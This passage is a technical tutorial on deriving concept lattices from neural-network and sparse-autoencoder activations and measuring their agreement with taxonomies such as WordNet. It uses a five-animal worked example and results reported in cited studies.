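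When labelled examples are available, the analyst can set the threshold halfway between the average activation of the objects that have a property and the average of those that lack it. The same rule works for language-model embeddings. For "mammal" and u1, the averages are 0.77 and 0.10, and the midpoint of 0.43 selects the right three animals. For "carnivore" and u1, the averages are 0.85 and 0.27, and the midpoint of 0.56 wrongly includes the bat because the two birds' very low activations lower the midpoint. A threshold of 0.65 would have excluded the bat. Like columns chosen to fit a taxonomy, a threshold chosen this way needs to be tested on new objects.

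### Latents that compete

Under all of these rules, once the threshold is set, whether a unit gets a cross depends only on its own activation. Zhang and colleagues call this absolute activation, in contrast to the relative activation of Top-K autoencoders. They use the term rank interference for cases where higher-scoring competitors remove a positive score.

Suppose we keep the two strongest units for each animal in the example. The eagle keeps u4 at 0.9 and u2 at 0.8 but loses u3 at 0.7. The sparrow is now the only animal with u3, so the category of birds disappears. The dog gains u4 at only 0.4, because it has no stronger second unit. The eagle has no cross for u3 because two other units responded more strongly, but a reader of the finished table could easily conclude that the eagle lacks the feature.

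The rule also limits the shape of the lattice. If every object has exactly k active latents, no object can have all the attributes of another and one more, so the eagle could not lie below the sparrow as a bird with an extra property. A concept that contains at least one object has at most k latents in its intent, so no chain from top to bottom has more than k + 2 concepts. L0 also cannot exceed k.

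The rule that adding a column preserves every old extent also fails when units compete. If the analyst adds a unit before picking the k strongest, the new unit can displace others and remove crosses from their columns. The convexity argument fails too, because the region where a Top-K latent is active can consist of several pieces. An extent may therefore include two inputs and leave out one that lies between them.

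### Noisy spike counts

A further difficulty with recorded neurons is that the same picture can produce a different number of spikes, or electrical pulses, each time. In the recordings that Endres and Földiák used, each picture appeared for 55 milliseconds and the next followed without a gap, so responses to successive pictures overlapped. A monkey saw a given picture between 1 and 15 times. The analysts had to choose a time window for counting spikes and a minimum count that qualified as a response, and either choice could have affected the lattice.

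They avoided fixing these values by hand and used a Bayesian method that averages over them. For each neuron, it works as follows:

1. Take one possible time window and count the spikes in it for every presentation of a picture. Take one possible boundary that divides the counts into a low and a high group.
2. Work out how well the division predicts which picture was on the screen. Each group has its own unknown probabilities for the S pictures, and the method starts by treating every set of probabilities as equally plausible.
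3. Average over these unknown probabilities. A group of N presentations, nₗ of them of picture l, contributes the factor (S − 1)! ∏ nₗ! / (N + S − 1)!. Multiplying the factors of the two groups gives the evidence for this window and boundary.
4. Repeat this for all windows and boundaries and average over them, giving more weight to those with more evidence. The result is Pᵤ, the probability that a response belongs to the high group.
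5. Put a cross in the table if Pᵤ is above 0.5.

In an invented example, a monkey sees two pictures three times each. If a boundary puts all the presentations of one picture in the low group and all those of the other in the high group, each group contributes 1/4 and the evidence is 1/16. If each group instead contains two presentations of one picture and one of the other, each contributes 1/12 and the evidence is 1/144, so the first boundary gets nine times the weight of the second.

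The same calculation without any boundary gives the evidence for the null hypothesis that the spike count carries no information about the picture. In the invented case this is 1/140. The evidence for the clean division is almost nine times as high, and the evidence for the mixed one is slightly lower. Endres and Földiák excluded a neuron if its null hypothesis had a probability above one in a million, or if the timing of the window remained uncertain by more than 20 milliseconds. They wanted the two levels of response that preserve the most information about the pictures, and did not claim that real neurons have only two.

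Endres and colleagues point out that the final cut at 0.5 minimises the chance of putting a response in the wrong group. A cut on raw activations has no such justification. Even so, a response with Pᵤ = 0.51 gets a cross and one with 0.49 does not. Endres and Földiák tested how much this mattered by raising the cut, and up to 0.7 they lost none of the structures they had described. Some pictures moved upwards in the lattice, as expected when an object loses attributes.

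### Several cut-offs and degrees

One remedy for borderline cases is ordinal scaling, which gives each unit several attributes, one per cut-off. An object above a high cut-off is also above the lower ones, so a unit's columns are nested. With cut-offs at 0.35 and 0.65, the example has eleven concepts, including the mammals (u1 above 0.35) and, directly below them, {dog, cat} (u1 above 0.65). No single threshold above 0.35 gave both.

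Ordinal scaling, however, changes the meaning of {dog, cat} to "the animals that activate u1 most strongly". It turns the strength of a response into a level of the hierarchy, so a blurred picture of a dog could drop out of the lower category while still being classed as a mammal. Each extra cut-off also adds columns, which increases the chances of an accidental match with a human class.

When Endres and colleagues used a single cut at 0.5, cartoon faces were high in the lattice and monkey faces were low. They then used ordinal scaling to test whether this order depended on the cut. They selected three neurons that responded to faces and gave each one attributes for Pᵤ above 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If cartoons had produced stronger responses than monkey faces, the new attributes could have reversed the order. Monkey faces stayed at the bottom, which makes it less likely that the order was an accident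 of the cut at 0.5, though the check covered only three neurons.

Graded membership avoids cut-offs in the table. Each cell holds a degree between 0 and 1, and objects and attributes also belong to a concept by degrees. The Łukasiewicz rule, a common way to calculate these degrees, subtracts an object's largest shortfall from 1. The dog and the cat share u1 to degree 0.8 and u4 to degree 0.4, the lower of their two activations in each case. The bat falls short of these degrees by 0.2 on u1 and 0.1 on u4, so it belongs to the closure of {dog, cat} to degree 0.8. The sparrow and the eagle fall short by 0.7 on u1, so they belong to degree 0.3.

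The result shows that the bat is close to the dog and the cat without being quite like them, which the yes/no table at 0.5 loses. But the lattice can be much larger, because with degrees in steps of 0.1 there are 161,051 graded sets of five animals instead of 32 ordinary ones. Bartl and Konecny (2014), in *Formal L-concepts with Rough Intents*, study graded concepts with two intents each and warn that their lattices can grow very large. And since membership in a taxonomy is yes or no, the analyst still has to apply a threshold at the end to compare the two.

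### How much of the classifier survives

Hirth and Hanika (first posted in 2022, revised in 2026) measured what a threshold loses in image classifiers. They used Fruits-360, a collection of fruit and vegetable photographs, and varied the last hidden layer's size, from 16 to 512 units, and its activation function, which turns a unit's weighted input into its output. They trained ten networks for each combination.

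Each picture then has a row of activations, and each class has a row of output weights. A nearest-neighbour classifier assigns a picture to the class whose row is most similar to its own. Fidelity is the share of pictures on which this classifier agrees with the network. Hirth and Hanika measured fidelity with the original numbers and again after using a threshold of zero to turn both kinds of row into yes/no attributes. The table gives the range of average fidelity across the six layer sizes.

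| Activation function | Output | Fidelity with numbers | Fidelity after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | between −1 and 1 | 98.3–99.8% | 94.3–97.8% |
| ReLU | zero or positive | 99.7–99.9% | 79.9–90.0% |
| Swish | positive or slightly negative | 99.5–99.9% | 77.1–89.6% |
| Linear | the input unchanged | 99.9% | 55.5–81.5% |

Nearly all of the loss of fidelity comes from applying the threshold, since fidelity is at least 98 per cent throughout when the original numbers are used. Tanh units lose the least and linear units the most, although a threshold of zero divides the activations of both almost evenly. This is probably because Tanh flattens out towards −1 and 1, which leaves fewer values near zero, where a small change would flip the attribute. Hirth and Hanika also tried means, medians, separate medians for each unit and a threshold based on the estimated distribution of values, but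 zero consistently gave the best fidelity.

Their results for 24 ready-made ImageNet classifiers vary much more. In EfficientNet-B7, which uses Swish, fidelity falls only from 0.985 to 0.957. In two networks that use ReLU, it falls from 0.945 to 0.552 (VGG16) and from 0.999 to 0.000 (ResNet152V2). Of the 16 ReLU networks, 12 fall below 0.04.

ReLU never gives a negative output, so "not above zero" means exactly zero, and Hirth and Hanika see this as one reason for the failure. The layer's design probably matters too. Each unit in the last hidden layer of ResNet152V2 averages ReLU outputs over all positions in the picture, so it is zero only if every output is zero. Almost every unit is then above zero for almost every picture, and the rows look alike, as they do for the five animals at 0.05. VGG16 does not average in that layer, so more exact zeros remain. In EfficientNet-B7, the activations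 average −0.041 and fall on both sides of zero, so their sign carries information.

ResNet152V2's activations identified the classes almost perfectly until the threshold removed the differences, so a fidelity of zero doesn't mean that the network lacks useful categories. For networks of this kind, Hirth and Hanika suggest using several levels per unit or taking thresholds from the data.

Thresholding can also make a decision tree agree more closely with the network. For five Tanh networks with 16 units, a tree built on the original numbers agreed with the network in less than 2 per cent of cases, compared with between 88 and 99 per cent for a tree built on the thresholded values. Weights and activations have different ranges, and turning both into yes/no attributes probably made them comparable for the tree.

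High fidelity does not guarantee that the lattice recovers a taxonomy, because rows can distinguish the classes without containing the shared attributes that a hierarchy requires. A network with one unit per class, active only for that class, could have perfect fidelity, but its lattice would be as flat as that of Endres and Földiák's local code.

The best threshold can differ between the two goals. At 0.65, all five animals have different rows, so a classifier could identify each of them, but the mammal concept is missing. At 0.35, the dog and the cat have the same row, so no classifier could separate them, but the table yields concepts for mammals, birds and carnivores, with carnivores correctly placed below mammals.

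## Lattice size, noise and pruning

Once the rows, columns and threshold are chosen, an analyst can compute the lattice, but it may be too large to read. The five animals gave nine concepts, while layers of real networks give thousands or millions. Many of these may exist only because a few cells in the table are wrong.

### Upper limits and reported sizes

Either the extent or the intent is enough to identify a concept. A context with |G| objects and |M| attributes has 2^|G| sets of objects and 2^|M| sets of attributes, so it can have at most 2^min(|G|, |M|) concepts. For five animals and four units, the limit is 2⁴ = 16.

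Some tables reach this limit. If a table has as many objects as attributes, and each object lacks exactly one attribute, which all the other objects have, then every set of attributes is an intent. Such a table with 20 rows and 20 columns has only 20 empty cells but more than a million concepts.

Dichotomic scaling gives n units 2n attributes, for which the general formula allows up to 4ⁿ concepts. The limit is lower because a unit cannot be both active and not active for the same object. If a concept contains at least one object, its intent includes "active", "not active" or neither for each unit, which allows at most 3ⁿ intents. The only other possible concept has no objects and all 2n attributes. The limit is therefore 3ⁿ + 1. For the four units of the example, this is 82, and they produce fifteen concepts.

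Hirth and Hanika report lattice sizes for their five classifiers of fruit and vegetables, with 16 and with 32 units. The table compares these sizes with the limits set by the number of units.

| Units | Attributes | Limit | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | active | 65,536 | 5,200–6,573 |
| 16 | active, not active | 43,046,722 | 126,487–134,100 |
| 32 | active | 4.3 billion | 150,884–198,152 |
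| 32 | active, not active | 1.9 quadrillion | 3.2–3.8 million |

In the last row, four of the classifiers have between 3.5 and 3.8 million concepts, and the simplest has 3.2 million. All the lattices are well below their limits, but doubling the number of units still multiplied the number of concepts by 23 to 35.

The photographs show 131 kinds of fruit and vegetable. A taxonomy with these kinds as its leaves, in which every higher class divides into at least two, has at most 261 nodes. Even the smallest of these lattices has about twenty times that many concepts, so most of them can't have a counterpart in such a taxonomy.

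The number of rows in a context is a poor predictor of lattice size. *Concept Stability as a Tool for Pattern Selection* (Buzmakov, Kuznetsov and Napoli, 2014) reports about 2 million concepts from 100 chess positions, but 2,988 from 1,066 solar flare records.

### One wrong cross

A trained classifier normally gives the same activations each time it processes the same picture. Noise in its table comes mostly from incidental content in the pictures, such as a dog behind a sparrow, or from activations that fall just on the wrong side of the threshold.

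Suppose such an accident gives the sparrow a cross for u1 in the example. The extent of u1 becomes {dog, cat, bat, sparrow}, so the lattice loses the category of mammals. It also loses the bat's own concept, because the sparrow now has both of the bat's units. The wrong cross removes these two concepts and adds three, with extents {dog, cat, bat, sparrow}, {bat, sparrow} and {sparrow}, which brings the total to ten. A missing cross can do similar damage, as when the eagle lost its cross for u3 to stronger units and the category of birds disappeared.

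A single wrong cross can at most double the number of concepts, because removing the affected column adds no extents and adding the altered column back at most doubles their number. But the effects of several errors can multiply. Suppose five units are active for the same 100 pictures of birds and no others, so that together they produce one category. If each unit is then inactive for a different one of these pictures, every selection of one or more units gives a different extent. The one category becomes 31, each containing 95 to 99 of the 100 pictures.

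Klimushkin and Obiedkov (2010), in *Approaches to the selection of relevant concepts*, write that lattices built from noisy data are typically large and hard to interpret. Kuznetsov and Makhalova (2016), in *On interestingness measures of formal concepts*, warn that even a little noise can make the number of concepts grow exponentially. A large lattice may therefore reflect many distinctions in the network's activations, or only a few distinctions with noise in them.

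### Iceberg lattices

The simplest way to prune a lattice is to keep only concepts whose extents have at least a minimum size. The result is called an iceberg lattice and consists of the top part of the full lattice. Extents shrink on the way down, so every concept above a retained one is also retained. An algorithm can therefore start at the top and stop along each path when the extents fall below the minimum, without computing the rest.

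The method is similar to the standard data mining task of finding groups of products that customers often buy together. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017) explains that the intents of the iceberg lattice are enough to calculate how often every other frequent combination of attributes occurs.

If each concept must cover at least two animals, the example keeps the concepts for all animals, mammals, fliers, hunters and birds, and loses those for the bat, the cat and the eagle. No remaining concept is below both fliers and hunters. *Efficient construction of the lattice of frequent closed patterns* (2013) points out that an iceberg lattice preserves only joins, so strictly speaking it is not a lattice.

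The loss at the bottom of the lattice, where the specific classes are, is more serious for a comparison with a taxonomy. If a collection of pictures divides equally into 1,000 classes, each class contains 0.1 per cent of them, so a minimum extent of 1 per cent would remove every concept that matches a single class, however well the network recognises that class. Kuznetsov and Makhalova also object that the method can discard rare concepts of interest.

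A minimum size also does not remove noise that affects large categories. In the example of the five bird units, any minimum up to 95 pictures keeps all 31 near-copies.

### Stability

The stability index measures how much a concept depends on particular objects. For a concept with extent A and intent B, it is the share of subsets of A that have the same intent:

Stab(A, B) = |{C ⊆ A : C′ = B}| / 2^|A|

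This is also the probability that B remains the intent if each object in A has an independent 50 per cent chance of staying in the table. The mammal concept has the extent {dog, cat, bat}, which has eight subsets. Three of them share more than u1. The empty set shares all four units, {cat} shares u1 and u4, and {bat} shares u1 and u2. The other five share exactly u1, so the stability is 5/8. The table shows the stability of all nine concepts at a threshold of 0.5.

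| Concept | Animals in extent | Subsets with the same intent | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| mammals | 3 | 5 of 8 | 0.63 |
| animals | 5 | 17 of 32 | 0.53 |
| birds | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| bat, cat and eagle | 1 each | 1 of 2 each | 0.50 each |
| fliers | 3 | 3 of 8 | 0.38 |
| hunters | 2 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

Removing every concept with stability below 0.5 would leave mammals and birds side by side and eliminate the fliers and hunters, which have no place in the zoological tree. The example was built by hand, so this result does not establish a general pattern. Adding a moth that activates only u2 would leave the same nine concepts in the same order, but it would raise the stability of the fliers to 11/16, moving them above the mammals. A second dog would raise the stability of the mammals to 13/16. Stability therefore depends on how many ordinary members of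 a category the analyst happened to include, even though these members do not change the structure of the lattice.

Pruning by stability works best in cases like the five bird units. If the table contains no other units, the concept with all five units in its intent has 95 pictures and a stability of 1, since each of these pictures activates every unit. A concept with four units in its intent also contains the one picture that the fifth unit missed. Half the subsets of its pictures leave that picture out and so share all five units, which makes the stability 1/2. Concepts with only one unit in their intent have a stability of 1/16. Keeping only concepts with stability above 1/2 removes all but one of the 31 near-copies, but the remaining concept lacks the five missed pictures.

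Calculating stability can take longer than building the lattice. The problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions can be checked quickly. For the 100 chess positions, Buzmakov and colleagues needed 30 seconds to build the lattice and about two hours to calculate the stability of every concept.

Δ is an estimate of stability that takes less computation. It is the smallest number of objects that must be removed from a concept to reach one directly below it. Any subset of the concept's objects that contains none of those removed has a larger intent. Such subsets make up 2^(−Δ) of the total, so stability is at most 1 − 2^(−Δ). For the mammals, Δ is 2 and the bound is 3/4, while the true value is 5/8. For the hunters, Δ is 1 and the bound is 1/2, twice the true value.

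### Tests of stability on real data

If a stable concept reflects something general, it should also appear in new data from the same source. Buzmakov and colleagues tested this on public datasets about mushrooms, plants, solar flares and applications to nursery schools. From each dataset they drew two samples with no objects in common, built a lattice for each sample and looked for intents that occurred in both.

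In large tables, most stabilities are close to 1, so they used a logarithmic scale, −log₂(1 − Stab), on which a stability of 31/32 becomes 5. They needed a threshold of about 5 or 6 for 99 per cent of the stable concepts in one sample to appear in the other. With small samples, the threshold they needed varied more between datasets.

No category in the running example is stable by this standard, and the mammals score only 1.4. A concept with n objects cannot score above n unless its intent contains every attribute in the table. A cutoff of 5 therefore removes almost every concept with fewer than five objects, so it also acts as a minimum extent size.

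A concept that appears in two samples is not an accident of sampling, but it can still result from a systematic error. For example, if many bird pictures show branches and a unit responds to branches, a concept that mixes birds with other animals in trees will appear in both samples.

Kuznetsov and Makhalova tested the effect of wrong cells. They changed each cell with a fixed probability in four artificial tables with simple lattices and in a fragment of the mushroom data with 500 objects and 14 attributes. They then checked how well various measures distinguished the concepts of the original table from those the noise had created. They scored each measure by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

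Stability gave some of the most consistent results across the tables. Estimates of stability that take less computation generally scored above 0.7, but they got worse as noise increased, because they depend on neighbouring concepts and noise adds many false neighbours to the lattice. For most measures, the structure of the original lattice mattered more than the amount of noise. One of these measures scored from 0.67 to 0.95, depending on the table.

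Studies disagree about how well the separation index, an alternative to stability, handles noisy data. The index is the number of crosses within a concept divided by the number of all crosses in its rows and columns. *On mining complex sequential data by means of FCA and pattern structures* (2015) describes it as less reliable on noisy data than stability, whereas Kuznetsov and Makhalova include it among the most suitable measures for such data. However, they also found that its quality varied considerably with lattice structure, which may explain part of the disagreement.

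A concept can be robust without corresponding to a category that people use. In *On Evaluating Interestingness Measures for Closed Itemsets* (2014), Buzmakov, Kuznetsov and Napoli ranked combinations of attributes without using the class labels. They then kept the combinations for which at least 90 per cent of the objects belonged to one class, and measured how well the top-ranked ones identified that class in new data. The table compares stability with support, the number of objects in the extent.

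| Class | Support | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.891 | 0.946 |
| Edible mushrooms | 0.927 | 0.954 |
| Democrats, from voting records | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| Republicans, from voting records | 0.883 | 0.921 |
| Nursery: not recommended | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Nursery: priority | 0.785 | 0.725 |
| Nursery: special priority | 0.876 | 0.851 |

Stability was clearly better for three classes and clearly worse for two. It seems useful for filtering noise, but these results give little reason to expect the most stable concepts to be the closest to human classes. None of the tests used a table from a neural network, where many columns may be nearly identical. *On mining complex sequential data* cautions that unstable concepts can contain important information.

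### Irreducible concepts and implications

The lattice can also be described more briefly, without deleting anything from it, by listing only its meet-irreducible concepts, which generate all the others by intersection. There is at most one of these per attribute, so 16 units with negations give at most 32 concepts to list instead of more than 126,000.

The short list leaves out categories that arise only from combinations, such as flying mammals. Comparing this list with a taxonomy would mostly test single units and neglect the intersections that formal concept analysis adds. The list also does not protect against noise. In the example of the five bird units, the five irreducible concepts are those with a single unit in their intents, and they have the lowest stability of all 31 concepts.

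The Galois sub-hierarchy, a less strict selection, keeps the smallest concept containing each object and the largest concept with each attribute, so it has at most |G| + |M| concepts. In the example, it drops only the top and bottom concepts, but in a larger lattice it can omit many intermediate categories.

Implications offer another complete description. For the five animals, three rules are enough:

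- u3 implies u2.
- u2 and u4 together imply u3.
- u1, u2 and u3 together imply u4.

Of the 16 possible sets of units, the first rule excludes four, the second excludes two more and the third excludes one. The remaining nine are the intents of the lattice. The third rule holds only because no animal activates u1, u2 and u3 together, so a list of implications may include rules that no object illustrates.

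Hirth and Hanika note that an analyst can compute implications without constructing the whole lattice. But the implications alone do not show which animals belong to a category or how many there are, so the analyst has to find the category's extent in the table before comparing it with a human class. An exact implication also fails if there is a single exception, such as the penguin.

### Tolerant inclusion

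Tolerant inclusion allows for such exceptions. It accepts A as part of B if the share |A ∩ B| / |A| reaches a set threshold, such as the 70 per cent that Zhang and colleagues require for a latent to cover a class. If nine of ten birds activate the "flier" unit, a hierarchy with that threshold still places birds under fliers.

Data miners call this share the confidence of a rule. Kwuida and Ignatov (2021), in *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning*, trace the idea to partial implications, which existed in formal concept analysis before data miners adopted them as association rules.

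Inclusion is no longer transitive when it tolerates exceptions. Suppose A has 10 items, 7 of them in B, and B has 100 items, 70 of them in C. If 70 per cent is enough for inclusion, A counts as part of B and B as part of C, even though A and C may share no items. A diagram drawn from these pairs would place A two levels below C, and a reader would naturally conclude that members of A belong to C.

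The danger depends on the relative sizes of A and B. At least 0.7|A| items of A are in B, and at most 0.3|B| items of B are outside C, so A and C must share at least 0.7|A| − 0.3|B| items. If A and B are equally large, at least 40 per cent of A is in C. If A is less than three-sevenths the size of B, A and C may share no items. Specific classes in a taxonomy are often much smaller than the classes above them, so this case is common. Raising the level from 70 to 99 per cent guarantees some overlap whenever A is more than 1/99 the size of B.

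Tolerance also allows two different sets to include each other, so the relation isn't a partial order. For example, two sets of ten items with seven in common include each other at the 70 per cent level. Tolerance also favours very large sets. A unit that is active for 80 per cent of all pictures will cover many classes at the 70 per cent level, whatever it represents.

Biclustering tolerates missing crosses within whole blocks of the table by looking for sets of rows and columns in which most cells have a cross. The 100 bird pictures and five units would make a single block with 495 crosses out of 500, so the original category would remain intact. But the analyst has to decide how dense a block must be and how much blocks may overlap, and the blocks may not form a lattice.

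An analyst can avoid the transitivity problem by building the hierarchy with exact inclusion and using tolerance only to compare individual extents with human classes. Each tolerant comparison then involves only one pair of sets, so no conclusion depends on a chain of them.

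## Measuring agreement between a lattice and a taxonomy

A concept lattice consists of sets of objects and a taxonomy consists of names and the links between them, so an analyst needs to put both in the same form to compare them. The simplest way is to write the taxonomy as a formal context as well.

### A taxonomy as a formal context

The rows are the same objects as in the network's table, and each taxonomic class X supplies one attribute, "falls under X". An object gets a cross for every class that contains it, however general. Zoology sorts the five animals into animals, mammals, carnivorans (members of the order Carnivora) and birds:

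| | animal | mammal | carnivoran | bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | × | × | × | |
| cat | × | × | × | |
| bat | × | × | | |
| sparrow | × | | | × |
| eagle | × | | | × |

The lattice of this table has five concepts, one for each class and an empty one at the bottom.

Because both tables have the same rows, one table can hold the columns of both. A class adds no new extents if it is already an extent of the network's table; otherwise it adds at least itself. At a threshold of 0.35, adding all four classes to the network's table leaves the number of concepts at nine. At 0.5, the carnivoran class adds {dog, cat} as a new extent, which raises the number to ten.

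### Preparing WordNet

Comparing a lattice with a real taxonomy first requires assigning each object to a class in the taxonomy. This is easy for ImageNet because its classes are WordNet synsets. Other datasets have labels with no exact counterpart in WordNet. The nearest synset to "Apple Red 1" in Fruits-360 is "apple", which also covers the other varieties, so a comparison with WordNet cannot show whether a network should separate them.

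Many words also belong to several synsets. If the row for "bat" takes its crosses from every sense of the word, a picture of the animal falls under both "mammal" and "artifact", and a network that correctly separates bats from tools gets a lower agreement score. *Learning Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora using Formal Concept Analysis* (Cimiano, Hotho and Staab, 2005) treats each word as one concept and sets the problem aside. Choosing a sense for each object is safer. This is quick for a picture, but a token's sense depends on the sentence, so someone has to label each occurrence.

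Using words as objects can create classes that WordNet lacks. In *Concept Neighbourhoods in Lexical Databases*, Priss and Old built small contexts from WordNet with words as objects and the words of their hypernyms as attributes. One extent was {sopor, slumber, sleep}, which is not a synset. It arose because the synsets {sleep, sopor} and {sleep, slumber} share a hypernym.

A synset with multiple hypernyms needs no special treatment. A dog gets crosses for "canine", "domestic animal" and everything above either. The taxonomy's lattice will then contain intersections, such as domestic carnivores, that WordNet does not list. The analyst should count only the listed synsets when measuring how many human classes the network has.

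Uneven depth can distort that count. In WordNet 3.0, nine synsets on the path from "entity" down to "vertebrate" contain all five animals, and both "mammal" and "placental" contain the dog, the cat and the bat. If we count these synsets separately and add "carnivore" and "bird", the network's lattice at 0.5 contains 12 of 13 classes. If we count each distinct set of animals once, it contains 3 of 4. The second figure is more informative because nine of the twelve matches are the same set.

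Depth is also a poor guide to generality. In WordNet, "bird" is one step below "vertebrate" and "carnivore" is three steps below "vertebrate". Cutting WordNet at a fixed level would therefore mix broad classes with narrow ones. This is a reason to compare sets of objects rather than levels.

### The closure test

The strictest test of a single class C is whether it is an extent, meaning that it equals its closure, C″. The carnivorans fail at 0.5 because their closure includes the bat. The test uses only the table, so it works even when the lattice has millions of concepts.

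Recall is the share of taxonomic classes that are extents, and precision is the share of extents that are taxonomic classes. The table omits extents with fewer than two animals because they do not group anything.

| Threshold | Classes found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | animal, mammal, carnivoran, bird | 4/4 | 4/6 |
| 0.5 | animal, mammal, bird | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| 0.65 | animal, carnivoran, bird | 3/4 | 3/5 |
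| 0.85 | animal | 1/4 | 1/1 |

The thresholds 0.5 and 0.65 give the same scores on both measures, but the lattice lacks carnivorans at 0.5 and mammals at 0.65. The two scores don't show this difference, so a study should also list the missing classes.

The perfect precision at 0.85 is uninformative because the only extent left is the set of all animals, and every lattice has a top concept that contains all its objects. Excluding the class of all animals lowers recall to 2/3 at 0.5 and to zero at 0.85.

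A single exception among hundreds of pictures is enough to fail the closure test. Zhang and colleagues also use a weaker condition, calling a label "label-closed" if the region the network assigns to it does not fully contain any other label. With carnivorans and birds as the only labels, the carnivorans pass this condition at 0.5 because their closure includes the bat but no bird. The two conditions can give very different results for the same network. For tokens grouped by first letter in Gemma-2-2B, 61 per cent of cases were label-closed, but the latent assigned to a letter approximately matched the letter's tokens in only 5 per cent.

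### Best overlap

An analyst can match a class C to the extent A that overlaps most with it, even if no extent equals C. The Jaccard index J measures this overlap as |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|, the number of objects in both sets divided by the number in either. The F1 score equals 2J / (1 + J), which increases with J, so both measures select the same extent for a given class. However, their averages over many classes can rank two lattices differently.

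An extent that omits some members of a class can match the class better than its closure does. At 0.65, the dog and the bat have no unit in common, so the closure of the mammals is the set of all five animals, with a Jaccard index of 3/5 and an F1 of 0.75. The extent {dog, cat} omits the bat but has a Jaccard index of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8. The closure must contain every member of the class, so one unusual member can force it to include many non-members.

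But {dog, cat} is also the best match for the carnivorans, so one extent is counted for two classes. The same happens at 0.5, where the mammal extent is the best match for both classes. The mean Jaccard index over the four classes is 0.92 at both 0.65 and 0.5. If each extent may match only one class, the highest possible mean falls to 0.81 at 0.65 and 0.83 at 0.5.

Partial credit also inflates the score of a lattice with no meaningful hierarchy. At 0.85, the lattice has no category that groups some of the animals and excludes others, but the set of all five animals still scores 1 for animals, 0.6 for mammals and 0.4 each for carnivorans and birds, for a mean of 0.60.

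### "Is a kind of" pairs

Another measure compares the pairs in which one class lies below another, because a lattice can contain the right classes in the wrong places. The zoological tree has four such pairs: mammal, carnivoran and bird each lie below animal, and carnivoran also lies below mammal. All of these are direct links except carnivoran to animal, which has mammal in between.

| Threshold | Recall, all pairs | Precision, all pairs | Recall, direct links | Precision, direct links |
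|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4/4 | 4/8 | 2/3 | 2/6 |
| 0.5 | 2/4 | 2/5 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.65 | 2/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | 0/4 |
| 0.85 | 0/4 | no pairs | 0/3 | no links |

If two classes are both exact extents, the lattice must preserve any inclusion between them, because it contains the same two sets as the taxonomy. Counting all pairs therefore mainly penalises missing classes again. Direct links are more informative because they also reveal categories that come between a class and its parent. Even at 0.35, where the lattice has all four classes, birds lie under fliers rather than directly under animals.

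Comparing direct links also distinguishes the tied thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, mammals are directly below animals in both hierarchies. At 0.65, the lattice contains none of the human taxonomy's three direct links.

When extents match classes only approximately, the order has to be tested empirically. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) measure the share of inputs activating the child attribute that also activate the parent, which is the same share used for tolerant inclusion. If u1 were the parent of u4 at 0.5, the score would be 1/2, because u4 is active for the cat and the eagle, but only the cat also activates u1. They combine this test, which favours very broad parents, with others, such as how often an active parent comes with at least one active child. None of these tests uses a human taxonomy, so a hierarchy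 could pass them all and still group objects in ways that people never do.

Grandien and colleagues write that the field has no agreed requirements for a meaningful hierarchy of features, and that most comparisons with a known hierarchy have used small synthetic datasets. Researchers on learning taxonomies from text faced the same problem two decades earlier.

### Semantic cotopy and taxonomic overlap

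Maedche and Staab (2002), in *Measuring Similarity between Ontologies*, compared hierarchies using the semantic cotopy of each node, which is the set containing the node and all nodes above and below it. In the zoological tree, the cotopy of "mammal" is {animal, mammal, carnivoran, dog, cat, bat}. The taxonomic overlap of two hierarchies is the average Jaccard index between the cotopies of corresponding nodes. If a node's name occurred in only one hierarchy, they compared the node with the best-matching node in the other.

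A lattice needs a modified version because its inner nodes have no human names. Cimiano and colleagues keep only the names that both hierarchies share, and they remove each node from its own cotopy. If they kept the node, a flat hierarchy, where every word hangs directly from the root, would score well despite grouping nothing, because each word would match itself perfectly.

For a node c in hierarchy O₁, the modified score is

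max over c′ in O₂ of |SC(c) ∩ SC(c′)| / |SC(c) ∪ SC(c′)|,

where SC is the modified cotopy. Averaging over the unshared nodes of the learned hierarchy gives precision, and averaging over those of the human hierarchy gives recall. F is the harmonic mean of the two.

If the lattice and the taxonomy share only the names of the objects at the bottom, the cotopy of an inner node is its set of objects. Taxonomic overlap then equals the mean best Jaccard index, calculated in both directions. For the five animals at 0.5, recall is the 0.92 found above. Precision is 0.81, because fliers overlap with birds at 2/3 and hunters with animals at 2/5, while the other three extents match exactly. The values at 0.65 are the same, so this measure does not break the tie either.

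Cimiano and colleagues used it to evaluate lattices built from text. Their objects were nouns, and their attributes were grammatical roles with particular verbs, such as being the grammatical object of "rent". They marked a noun as having an attribute when the noun's probability, given the verb and role, exceeded a threshold. To turn the lattice into a hierarchy, they removed the bottom concept, attached each noun as a leaf and deleted inner nodes with only one leaf.

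They compared the results with two hand-made hierarchies, one for tourism with 293 concepts and one for finance with 1,223. The tourism texts contained more than 118 million tokens, and the finance texts, Reuters news from 1987, more than 185 million. The other methods in the table are clustering algorithms, which merge or split groups of nouns by overall similarity. All figures in the table are percentages.

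| Method | Tourism precision | Tourism recall | Tourism F | Finance precision | Finance recall | Finance F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal concept analysis | 29.33 | 65.49 | 40.52 | 29.93 | 37.05 | 33.11 |
| Complete linkage | 34.67 | 31.98 | 33.27 | 24.56 | 25.65 | 25.09 |
| Average linkage | 35.21 | 31.45 | 33.23 | 29.51 | 24.65 | 26.86 |
| Single linkage | 34.78 | 28.71 | 31.46 | 25.23 | 22.44 | 23.75 |
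| Bi-Section-KMeans | 32.85 | 28.71 | 30.64 | 34.41 | 21.77 | 26.67 |

The lattice has the best F in both domains because of its recall. In tourism, its recall is twice that of any other method, but its precision is the lowest of the five methods. Cimiano and colleagues attribute the higher recall to the larger number of concepts, which gives each human class more candidates to match.

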